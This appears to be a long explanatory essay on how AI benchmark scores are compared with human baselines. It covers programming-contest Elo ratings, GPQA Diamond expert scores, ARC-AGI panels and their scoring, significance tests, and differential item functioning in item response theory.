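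Google's rating of 3455 is based on one attempt at each of 222 problems from April to October 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026). Google left out problems rated 1500 or below, so the rating doesn't count any failures on them. Models sometimes fail problems that are easy for people of similar rating, whereas the Elo curve predicts that a player rated 3455 would fail a problem rated 1500 or below less than once in 70,000 attempts. OpenAI's o3 solved one problem rated 3300 and another rated 3400, but only one of its 1,162 solutions to a problem rated 2000 was correct.

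A model may also have seen the problems, or discussions of them, in training. OpenAI used contests held after its training data ended and searched that data for copies of the problems. Zheng and colleagues collected problems as they appeared in live contests. Even so, they found that the ratings of leading models fell sharply in the most recent rounds tested, with o4-mini-high dropping from above 2300 to about 1900. They suggest that problem setters had begun to choose tasks that defeat language models, to limit cheating. The style of the contests may also have changed.

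*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) reports a similar decline on three tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. The AI's score fell from the 2022 task to the 2024 task and again on the 2025 task, while the average contestant's score stayed between 36.8 and 38.5 out of 100. Leaked problems would produce this pattern, but with only three tasks it could easily be chance. The AI had a single submission without feedback, while contestants kept their best result on each part of a task.

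Some of the human contestants may be using AI. Codeforces has banned AI tools in rated contests since September 2024, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the site cannot check whether entrants comply. If many entrants use AI on problems that suit language models, those problems will look easier than they are for people working without it, and a model will get too little credit for solving them. OpenAI's 12 contests took place before the ban, when no rule restricted AI but the available models were much weaker. Google's 222 problems are more susceptible to this effect.

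### Ratings above the best people

If a system solved all 102 problems in OpenAI's set, the results would give only a lower bound on its rating, about 3740 by the usual 95% standard, as with an unbeaten chess engine. LiveCodeBench Pro's method would still give a definite number, but the prior would determine how far that number was above the ratings of the hardest problems. A method based on ranks would have the same problem with a system that came first in every contest.

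The lower bound depends on the least certain part of the human rating scale. Ten of the 102 problems have the set's highest difficulty rating, 3500, and these largely determine the bound. Very few people can solve such problems during a contest, so there are few results for estimating their difficulty. If nobody solves a problem, the Elo curve gives it no finite difficulty, and any rating assigned to it is a convention. A rating above every human entrant therefore means that the system solved nearly everything, but it is poor evidence of how far ahead the system is.

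### Entering the contest

Live contests remove several of these doubts because no entrant can have trained on the problems, the organisers choose them, and the time limit is enforced. OpenAI entered the 2024 IOI with a specialised system that had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just enough for a gold medal.

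AI systems reached the top of other contests in the following two years. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where teams of three students share one computer, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that Google's system solved a problem that no university team solved. Sakana AI's agent finished first among 804 entrants in a contest on AtCoder, a Japanese site, using $1,300 of computing.

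At the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest among some of the world's best competitive programmers, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the division for open-ended optimisation tasks, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. In a 2026 exhibition match in the other division, which requires exact solutions, an OpenAI system solved all five problems and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. By the 95% standard, five out of five again shows only that the system can solve at least 55% of problems like these.

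*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a live run. A system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron model attempted the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, before they were public. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, and the best contestant scored 498.27. The system had the same time limit as the contestants, the same 50 submissions per problem and no internet access, but it also had up to 760 GPUs and could write as many as 1,800 candidate programs for each problem. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version scored 304 with a single attempt at each and 502 with repeated sampling and feedback. A gold medal that year required 438.3.

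One contest is a small sample, but Ficek and colleagues provide a rare measure of how much luck was involved, because they later ran a more general version of the system five times on the 2026 problems. Its scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with the lowest about three points below the best contestant's score. The IOI did not supervise the live run or include it in the official results. Developers who take part unofficially can decide whether to publish after seeing the score, so announced successes may overstate how reliably such systems win.

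Official grading matters more in mathematics, where people must judge written proofs. Google and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's result was official, while OpenAI announced its own separately, as Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Antipov (2026), in *42 из 42 баллов. Нейросеть установила абсолютный рекорд на Международной математической олимпиаде*, reported that an AI system scored the full 42 points, which would only tie it with a person who also scored 42.

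The live results support the claim that AI systems using large amounts of computing power can outscore the best human entrants in a top programming contest. The 2026 AtCoder result is the most relevant for comparing AI with the world's best programmers, since the IOI admits only school pupils. None of these contests shows that a model giving only one answer per problem would win, or that the systems are better than people at programming work outside contests.

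When one team tests several models under the same rules, large gaps between their simulated ratings are good evidence of real differences in how well the models solve contest problems. The ratings also place a mid-range model among human entrants to within a few hundred points. They cannot show whether a model rated 3455 is better than a person rated 3400, because changing the number of attempts alone can move a rating by far more than 55 points.

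## Human baselines on shared questions

Most benchmarks for language models are simpler than a programming contest, because people and a model answer the same questions and someone compares the percentages they get right. Shared questions remove the need for a link, because both scores are already on one scale. But the human score, or baseline, can vary a great deal depending on who took the test, how they took it and how the questions were chosen. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the published human scores are 81.2%, 69.7% and 21.9%.

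### Three human scores on one science test

GPQA is a set of four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts wrote the questions. Two other experts in the same field and three non-experts, who had or were working towards PhDs in other fields, tried to answer each one. The non-experts could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts gave the right answer 65% of the time and non-experts 34%.

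GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA. Rein and colleagues kept a question if both experts got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong, although they also accepted questions on which one expert had made a clear mistake. Two of the human scores come from the same answers they used to select the questions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human baselines for many benchmarks, lists these scores as 81.2% for the experts and 21.9% for the non-experts.

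Both scores therefore partly reflect how the questions were selected. At most one of the three non-experts could be right on any question in the set, so their score could not exceed 33%. If each non-expert had a 34% chance of getting any question right, they would have been right on only 20% of the questions that passed the filter, because it removed the questions on which they happened to do well. Three new non-experts would still score 34% on the same questions. In practice the filter also picked out harder questions, so new non-experts would probably score somewhere in between. The published non-expert baseline of 21.9% is lower than the 25% expected from random guessing.

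The selection raised the experts' score. On every question, at least one of the two experts was right, so their joint score could not fall below 50%. Without the exception for clear mistakes, it would have been 100%. If the 81.2% is an average over both experts' answers, both were right on about 62% of the questions and only one was right on the other 38%.

The 69.7% comes from different people. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, for comparison with its model o1. These experts had no part in choosing the questions, and their lower score is what we would expect if the selection had inflated the first one. But OpenAI did not state how many experts it recruited, how long they had, whether they could search the web, or whether each of them answered all 198 questions. The documentation for a British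 government evaluation library, *GPQA*, wrongly credits the 69.7% to the original paper.

In the original study, each question went to experts in its own field, so the 81.2% combines the scores of many specialists rather than giving any one person's score on the whole test. If a third of the test is physics, a physicist who gets 70% of the physics questions and 30% of the others right would score about 43% overall. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o, which scored 50.6%, would score higher than every such scientist on the whole test but lower than each of them in their own subject.

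### When models passed the experts

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond. It scored 77.3%, and the early version o1-preview scored 73.3%. But o1's score was 3.9 points below the 81.2% baseline. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 83.4% and 81.3%, according to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*. o4-mini's lead over the higher baseline amounts to less than one question. Using that baseline therefore delays the date at which AI overtook the experts by about half a year.

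Most of o1's advantage came from physics, where it scored 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If OpenAI's experts scored about 70% in every subject, the chemists among them outscored o1.

Model scores can vary as much as human scores. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the research group Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes such differences to evaluation settings, which developers often do not publish. In a December 2025 test, the British library's developers got only 65.2% from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which came out more than a year after o1. GPT-5.1 had probably done very little reasoning, since it finished in two minutes, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%.

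The choice of baseline no longer matters much for the best models. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* list was 95.45% in September 2026, or nine wrong answers out of 198. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are near the maximum. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers GPQA one of the more defensible cases of models passing an expert baseline, partly because an independent audit found the large majority of Diamond questions valid. It also warns that the strongest headline results tend to come from developers grading their own systems. OpenAI, for example, tested both the model and the experts in 2024.

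### Whether a lead is larger than chance

OpenAI's experts scored 69.7%, which corresponds to 138 right answers out of 198, and o1 scored 77.3%, which corresponds to 153. If each figure comes from one answer per question, the formula √(p(1 − p)/198) gives standard errors of 3.3 points for the experts and 3.0 points for o1. For the 81.2% and 21.9% baselines, it gives 2.8 and 2.9 points. If we treat the experts' and o1's scores as independent, o1's lead of 7.6 points has a standard error of 4.4 points. The lead is therefore 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the 1.96 required by the usual 95% standard.

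This calculation ignores the fact that both sides answered the same questions. If some questions are hard for everyone, they lower both scores and do not affect the difference. McNemar's test takes this into account by using only the questions on which the two sides differ. Let b be the number that only the model got right and c the number that only the person got right. Then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

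and a value above 1.96 meets the 95% standard. For o1 and the experts, b − c is 15. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect b to be about 46 and c about 31, which gives a z of 1.7 again. If they tended to fail on the same questions, b might be 25 and c might be 10, and z would be 2.5. The published totals are compatible with both, so nobody can tell from them whether o1's lead was significant. Question-by-question results would settle it.

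McNemar's test has a limitation, because it treats the questions as a sample but the people as fixed. A significant result suggests that the model would also beat the same experts on new questions of the same kind. A claim about experts in general has to hold for new experts as well. Suppose J people each answer all I questions. The standard error of the model's average lead is then given by

(standard error)² = V_items / I + V_people / J + V_rest / (I × J)

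Here V_items is the variance of the model's lead across questions, V_people is the variance of people's true overall scores, and V_rest is the remaining variance in individual answers.

For example, suppose the three standard deviations are 40, 10 and 40 points, and 10 experts each answer 198 questions. The standard error of the human baseline is then 4.3 points. Using either ten times as many questions or four times as many experts would reduce it to 3.3 points. A common mistake is to treat the experts' 1,980 answers as independent, which would give a standard error of only 1 point if the average score were 70%.

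The calculation is easy if the researchers publish a table with a row for each person and a column for each question:

1. Find the model's lead over each person, and divide the standard deviation of these leads by √J.
2. Find the model's lead over the group on each question, and divide the standard deviation of these leads by √I.
3. Square the two results, add them and take the square root.

The result is slightly too large because it counts the last term of the formula twice. With only a few people, the threshold should also be higher than 1.96. If each person answered only some of the questions, as in the original GPQA study, the analyst can instead fit a Rasch model that treats both people and questions as random draws from larger populations.

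The model also gives different answers on different runs, but repeated runs easily average out this noise. If the claim is about one particular model, there is no population of models to sample. None of these methods corrects for how the questions were selected. The 21.9% would still be below the score expected from guessing even if it were estimated very precisely.

### The average person and the panel

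ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzles that need no specialist knowledge, so ordinary people are the natural comparison. In the first two versions, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists human scores of 77% and 98% for this version. The 77% is the average for people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs. The 98% is the score of a panel, which got credit for a puzzle if at least two people solved one or more of the puzzle's test grids within two attempts. A system that scored 85% would be above the average worker and below the panel.

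A panel score mainly shows that the puzzles are solvable. If ten people try each puzzle and each has a 50% chance of solving it, 99% of the puzzles will be solved by at least two of them, although the average member solves only half. On GPQA Diamond, a panel that got credit whenever one of its experts was right would score 100%, because Rein and colleagues removed every question that both experts had failed.

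For the second version, released in March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested over 400 people without special training in large sessions two or three months apart, mostly in San Diego (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The aim was to ensure that people could solve every task, so the 100% human figure for this version is also a panel result. The best entry in the foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on this version (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). That is below the panel's score but could easily be above the average person's.

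The third version consists of simple video games without instructions, called environments. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate environments at a test centre in San Francisco. They could spend at most 30 minutes on each environment, and received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each environment they solved. The foundation excluded the sessions of people who made little effort.

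Ten people tried each environment, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. Many of the environments were solved by six or more people, but the rule is lenient, because an environment that each person had only a 20% chance of solving would pass 62% of the time. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means at least two people solved each one.

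### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

The score for each level depends on how many actions a player needs. The foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the upper median, for example the third of four or five. If this person needed h actions and the AI system needed a, the system scores

(h / a)²

on that level, with limited extra credit for beating the human figure. Levels that the system does not finish score zero, and later levels count for more. The overall score is the average across environments and cannot exceed 100%.

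Because the ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A system that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline scores only 63%. Another could get the same score by playing very efficiently but failing the later levels of many games.

The average participant would also score below 100%, because some people did not finish every level and about half of those who completed a given level needed more actions than the median. A system that matched the baseline on every level would therefore score above the average participant, but not necessarily above the best.

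The human baseline also does not account for differences in time and cost. An AI system can reason for any length of time between moves because reasoning does not count as an action, while people had a time limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $340 to $475 per environment in its best runs, while the participants earned roughly $14 per environment plus the $5 bonus.

### One model with two scores

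When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

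In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter, according to Faisal. It also scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model is therefore at the human baseline or well below it, depending on the setup.

OpenAI had raised the issue before either model appeared. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

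Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the setup. But a person playing one of these games remembers their reasoning from earlier moves, so a setup that lets the model do the same is arguably closer to the human conditions. ARC Prize says the adapter contains no hints about the games. The same argument does not cover software with built-in strategies for the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a system built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but left it at 0% on another.

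The standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different developers because it is the same for all of them. The adapter result seems more informative for comparing models with people. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that the model plays these games more efficiently than the typical person who finishes them.

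### What published baselines leave out

Human baselines had similar problems before today's language models. By the early 2020s, programs had passed the human scores on two popular tests of language understanding, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) examined where those human scores came from.

The best programs beat the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, but on almost every task people had answered only a small part of the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the total. They scored 89.0%, with a standard error of about 3 points. The best program on that task scored 92.4%, only about one standard error higher.

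Methods of calculating the human score also differed. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the score was based on a majority vote among several people, but on one task it was the average of individual scores. For the first version of SQuAD, the researchers marked one person's answer against other people's, so a sensible answer could count as wrong because others had chosen different words. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may have led to careless work.

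Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". A careful person would be marked wrong on such a question, whereas a program trained on similar data can learn the patterns behind these errors.

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of general-purpose AI models. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI.

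In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks in which models answer questions about images. Of these papers, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that these are gaps in the documentation and that the studies themselves may have been careful.

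They also measured how much such details matter. In the main online study, 100 people answered 960 two-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Participants saw an image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing it.

| How people saw the image and question | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brief glimpse, question afterwards | 66.9% |
| Brief glimpse, question first | 68.7% |
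| Unlimited viewing, question afterwards | 75.8% |
| Unlimited viewing, question first | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested on the same questions, 13 beat people who glimpsed the image before reading the question, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and had unlimited time. The second comparison is fairer because models normally receive the question and image together, with no viewing limit.

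Even a test with unlimited viewing time does not measure the best that people can do. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but participants given unlimited time scored only 60.6%. They saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been invisible to them. A model that receives the full-resolution image has an advantage that has little to do with its reasoning.

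### What to report and what it costs

Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist that covers how researchers design a human baseline, how they carry it out and how they report it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI systems could help people misuse chemistry or biology. If a developer uses a human baseline, they ask it to report:

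- who the people were and how it recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI system's
- how it obtained their performance, which would include matters such as instructions, time and incentives

OpenAI's 2024 announcement falls short of this standard because it gives the experts' qualifications, but not their number or the conditions under which they worked. Kang and colleagues also recommend reporting how many people answered each question and how often they agreed, and giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring. When they restored the original answer options on some multiple-choice questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

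The main objection to rigorous baselines is that they take too much time and money. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* for testing people and AI systems as teams, but acknowledge that involving people is far slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions. Researchers need ethical approval and have to recruit and coordinate participants, which could delay work on new models. In response, Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing platforms and recruitment, using cheap automatic tests for routine screening, and saving studies with human participants for systems close to release.

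Collecting a human baseline often costs little compared with testing the models. If each of the 486 people who tested ARC-AGI-3 environments attended one session, their basic fees would total $56,000 to $68,000, not counting staff, premises or bonuses. A single run of GPT-6 Astra with the standard setup cost $26,000 to $48,000 at effort settings from medium to maximum. Each new model needs its own run but can be compared with the same human results.

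A better baseline for GPQA Diamond would be affordable too. Suppose 30 experts each answered 66 questions in their own field, at 15 minutes per question and $100 an hour. Their pay would total about $50,000, less than half of the roughly $120,000 it cost to create GPQA. Finding the experts may be harder than paying them, because people with deep knowledge of a subject usually have good jobs already.

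A human baseline adds nothing to a comparison between two models, or to a test of whether a model can complete a dangerous task at all. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers leave it out if they explain why it would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison. A rough baseline can be enough when the gap between model and human scores is very large, as it now is on GPQA Diamond. In September 2024 that gap was still too small, because o1 led OpenAI's experts by 7.6 points while the two published expert scores were 11.5 points apart.

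## Whether questions are equally hard for people and machines

Shared questions can link a human scale to a machine scale only if they are equally hard for people and machines of the same ability, and many are not. Questions that fail this condition show differential item functioning (DIF).

### Five questions, three results

Formally, an item has no DIF between people and machines if, at every ability θ,

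Pr(right answer | θ, person) = Pr(right answer | θ, machine)

Under the Rasch model, an item without differential item functioning (DIF) has the same difficulty for people and machines. If an item's difficulty is b_P for people and b_M for machines, its DIF is d = b_M − b_P.

Nobody can observe d directly. Let a typical person have ability θ_P and a typical AI system ability θ_M. The system's lead on the item, in logits, is then

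lead = (θ_M − b_M) − (θ_P − b_P) = (θ_M − θ_P) − d

A system's large lead over people on an item can mean that the system is more able or that the item suits machines. Subtracting the lead on one item from the lead on another cancels out the abilities, so the data show which of the two items suits machines better. But the average differential item functioning (DIF) cannot be estimated from the data, because making every item one logit harder for machines has exactly the same effect on the answers as making the machines one logit less able.

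Here is an invented test of five questions:

| Question | Typical person | Typical AI system | System's lead (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Recall an obscure date | 27% | 73% | +2 |
| B. Multiply two large numbers | 50% | 88% | +2 |
| C. Find the main point of a paragraph | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| D. Count objects in a crowded picture | 88% | 50% | −2 |
| E. Trace a route through a building | 95% | 73% | −2 |

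If A and B are the anchor, the system is ahead by 2 logits, or about 350 Elo points, and D and E look 4 logits too hard for machines. If D and E are the anchor, people are ahead by 2 logits, and A and B look 4 logits too easy for machines. Either pair passes the usual check perfectly, because its two points lie on a straight line.

Using all five questions gives a tie, but this assumes that the DIF averages zero across them. Adding three more multiplication questions like B would put the system 0.75 logits ahead. Dropping outliers works when most questions are free of DIF, but fails when the questions split into two groups of similar size, as they do here. An analyst can instead calculate the gap with every defensible set of anchor questions and report the range. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the data are not enough to determine who is ahead on the common scale,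 though they still show that the system multiplies better and counts worse.

### A scale calibrated on people

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, estimated question difficulty from people's answers alone, then scored a machine on the resulting scale. Each question consists of two sentences, and the test-taker decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They took 180 pairs from a Stanford data set. Five people had originally labelled each pair. All five had agreed on half of the pairs, and four of the five had agreed on the other half.

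About 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers answered each half of the questions, leaving 976 for one half and 983 for the other after attention checks. Lalor and colleagues removed questions that fitted the statistical model badly or hardly separated strong workers from weak ones, which left 124 questions in five scales. They then scored a neural network that other researchers had trained on the same Stanford data.

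| Type of question | Original labellers who agreed | Network's accuracy | Percentile among workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 5 of 5 | 96.5% | 45th |
| Contradiction | 5 of 5 | 87.9% | 94th |
| Contradiction | 4 of 5 | 78.9% | 96th |
| Neutral | 5 of 5 | 88.0% | 66th |
| Neutral | 4 of 5 | 83.0% | 67th |

The network was most accurate on the entailment questions, but its percentile was lowest there because people found them easy too. Its percentile hardly changed between the easier and harder versions of a question type, even where its accuracy fell by 9 points, as should happen on a scale that accounts for difficulty.

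The entailment result is imprecise, though. Every question on that scale has a difficulty at least 1.9 standard deviations below the average worker's ability, so an average worker gets nearly all of them right. With at most 30 questions, one or two mistakes could change a test-taker's ranking a lot.

The high percentiles for contradiction may partly reflect differential item functioning (DIF). One of the retained questions pairs "A person is shoveling snow" with "It rained today". The official answer is contradiction, but a worker could reasonably have answered neutral. A network can learn how the labellers usually treated such pairs from the roughly 550,000 training examples in the Stanford data. Data from a single network are not enough to separate this advantage from greater ability.

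### How far the two orders of difficulty agree

Estimating how hard questions are for machines requires answers from many machines. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, trained 1,000 neural networks on sentence pairs and another 1,000 to judge whether phrases from film reviews were positive or negative. They also tried a more complex type of network on both tasks. They fitted one Rasch model to the networks' answers and another to the answers of about 1,000 people, then compared how the two models ranked the questions by difficulty.

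| Rank correlation of difficulties | Sentence pairs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People and simpler networks | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| People and more complex networks | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The human figures rule out noise in the human data as the explanation. Among the roughly 180 sentence pairs, a question's difficulty rank for people differed from its rank for networks by about 40 places on average. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 60 places.

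Some of the largest disagreements are easy to understand. One pair of sentences describes two dogs playing in snow and a cat sleeping on a floor. The official answer is contradiction, and the simpler networks found this the easiest question of all. For people it was the 168th easiest, and many answered neutral, presumably because both scenes could be real. Another pair describes a girl unwrapping an item and states that she will find out what is under the paper. People found it fairly easy (55th), but it was among the hardest for both types of network. In the film reviews, people recognised praise in a phrase that mentioned little except the name Anthony Hopkins. The networks found it hard, probably because none of its words is obviously positive.

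Disagreement of this size badly weakens an anchor. Suppose that difficulties have a standard deviation of s logits in both groups and a correlation of r between them. If an analyst links the two scales through K shared questions, DIF alone gives the link a standard error of

s × √(2(1 − r) / K)

With s = 1.5, r = 0.5 and K = 10, this is 0.47 logits, or 82 Elo points. The earlier formula gave 0.08 logits for a link with 10 shared questions and 200 people per test, because it allowed only for chance in the answers. More test-takers would not reduce the 0.47, but a hundred shared questions would bring it down to 0.15, provided they are a fair sample of the field and do not favour either side.

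Among the networks of 2019, which were far weaker than today's language models, the more complex ones agreed more closely with people about which questions are hard. Lalor and colleagues expected better networks to agree more closely still, but the trend may not continue. *The answer may vary* (Buhl, 2025) tested whether large language models could predict the difficulty of 60 multiple-choice exam questions and so replace trials on a test population. Buhl concluded that the models' response patterns cast doubt on this use.

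Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike*, fitted a single model to the answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems on quiz questions. People did better on questions that required working out an answer from indirect clues, while large language models did better on those that asked for a specific fact. On a single ability scale, this pattern would appear as differential item functioning (DIF), but the model gives each test-taker several abilities, so the pattern appears as a difference in strengths. The model still assigns each question the same characteristics for both groups. Fitting it to people and machines separately would show whether those characteristics match.

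### Differences that come from the test conditions

Sometimes a question looks harder for machines because of how the researchers asked it. Jo and Wilson argue that models of human test-taking treat errors as random noise, whereas AI systems make systematic errors that depend on wording, settings and context. They add a term for this to the Rasch curve:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) + s(x)

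where s(x) is the shift caused by the wording x. A benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question, so its apparent difficulty for a model combines the content with the wording. Asking each question in several ways, of both people and models, would show how much of the DIF disappears when the wording varies.

The scoring method can have a similar effect. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combined two collections of results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. One collection recorded the probability that a model assigned to the right option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. For the 22 models in both collections, the right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates, even with question difficulties held fixed.

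A model that gives the right option a probability of 60% on every question scores 60% if its score is the average of those probabilities, but 100% if its most probable option counts as its answer. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into choices, much of the overall difference disappeared. Researchers score people only on the option they choose, so a scale that mixes human choices with machine probabilities would tend to place machines too low.

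### Repeated runs are not new test-takers

In *Quantifying ethical response in LLMs for medicine* (2026), Ebara and colleagues compared four language models with three physicians on 50 branching clinical scenarios that posed ethical dilemmas. Each option was scored on four ethical principles. According to Takayama and Shimizu, the item parameters were estimated from the answers of both physicians and models, and repeated runs of a model counted as simulated respondents.

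Three physicians are too few to test for differential item functioning (DIF). Even if exactly half of all physicians would choose well in a given scenario, three answers estimate its difficulty with a standard error of about 1.2 logits. All three would agree a quarter of the time, which gives no finite estimate. The estimate of the physicians' average is just as uncertain, because with three people the usual 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction.

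Running the models more often does not make up for the missing physicians or produce a population of models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated queries may reduce noise but do not create independent respondents. Suppose that each model finds individual questions easier or harder than its overall ability predicts, with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and that these differences stay the same from run to run. Four models with 25 runs each give 100 rows of data, and software that treats the rows as 100 test-takers will report a standard error of about 0.2 logits for a question of middling difficulty. But having only four models adds an error of 1/√4 = 0.5, so the true standard error is about 0.54, and more runs could not bring it below 0.5. If the 100 rows came from 100 unrelated models, it would be about 0.22.

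Different models are often related too. Takayama and Shimizu used 6,544 model entries, but many are versions of a few base models. When they plotted ability against average score in one subject, versions of the Mistral model formed a separate band. Such a collection has many fewer independent test-takers than entries.

### When the models are too alike

Liu, Bhandari and Pardos calibrated questions with six language models in 2025 and compared the results with a human calibration. As Takayama and Shimizu report, the models covered only a narrow range of ability, which distorts a calibration.

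One problem is that the human and machine scales can have different units. Many programs set the standard deviation of ability to 1 in whichever group they analyse. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 logit among people and 0.25 logits among models. Two questions that differ in difficulty by 1 logit would be 1 unit apart on the human scale and 4 units apart on the machine scale. An analyst who only shifts one scale to match the other will get the distances badly wrong. The full linking formula, which includes a ratio of standard deviations, can correct the unit, but only if the shared questions' difficulty estimates are reliable in both groups.

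Question difficulties estimated from AI models often will not match those estimated from people, because a group with a narrow range of ability provides little information about questions far from its own level. If 20 models all have an ability of 2 and a question has a difficulty of −2, each model has a 98% chance of getting it right. All 20 will succeed about 70% of the time, and their answers will then give no finite estimate of the question's difficulty, even if the question is useful for separating weak human readers from average ones.

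Of the 14,042 MMLU questions, 3,697 had an estimated discrimination of zero, meaning that more able models did no better on them than less able ones. In high school mathematics, the figure was 121 of 270. Many of these questions would presumably separate strong pupils from weak ones.

In 2019, Lalor and colleagues avoided a narrow range of performance by training their networks on different amounts of data and replacing varying numbers of the training labels with wrong ones. As a result, some networks performed very well and others poorly. This solves the statistical problem, but a network that is weak because of false labels won't necessarily fail the same questions as weak human readers.

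### Rating what a question demands

Another approach is to set the difficulty of questions without using anyone's answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) does this with ADeLe, a set of 18 scales for the demands of a task, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular field. A rubric describes each level of each scale, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate every question. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

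Zhou and colleagues describe the method as "non-populational": a question rated 3 for reasoning keeps that rating whoever answers it, whereas in item response theory a question's difficulty depends on who took the test. People and AI systems could therefore answer entirely different questions and still receive ability scores on the same scales.

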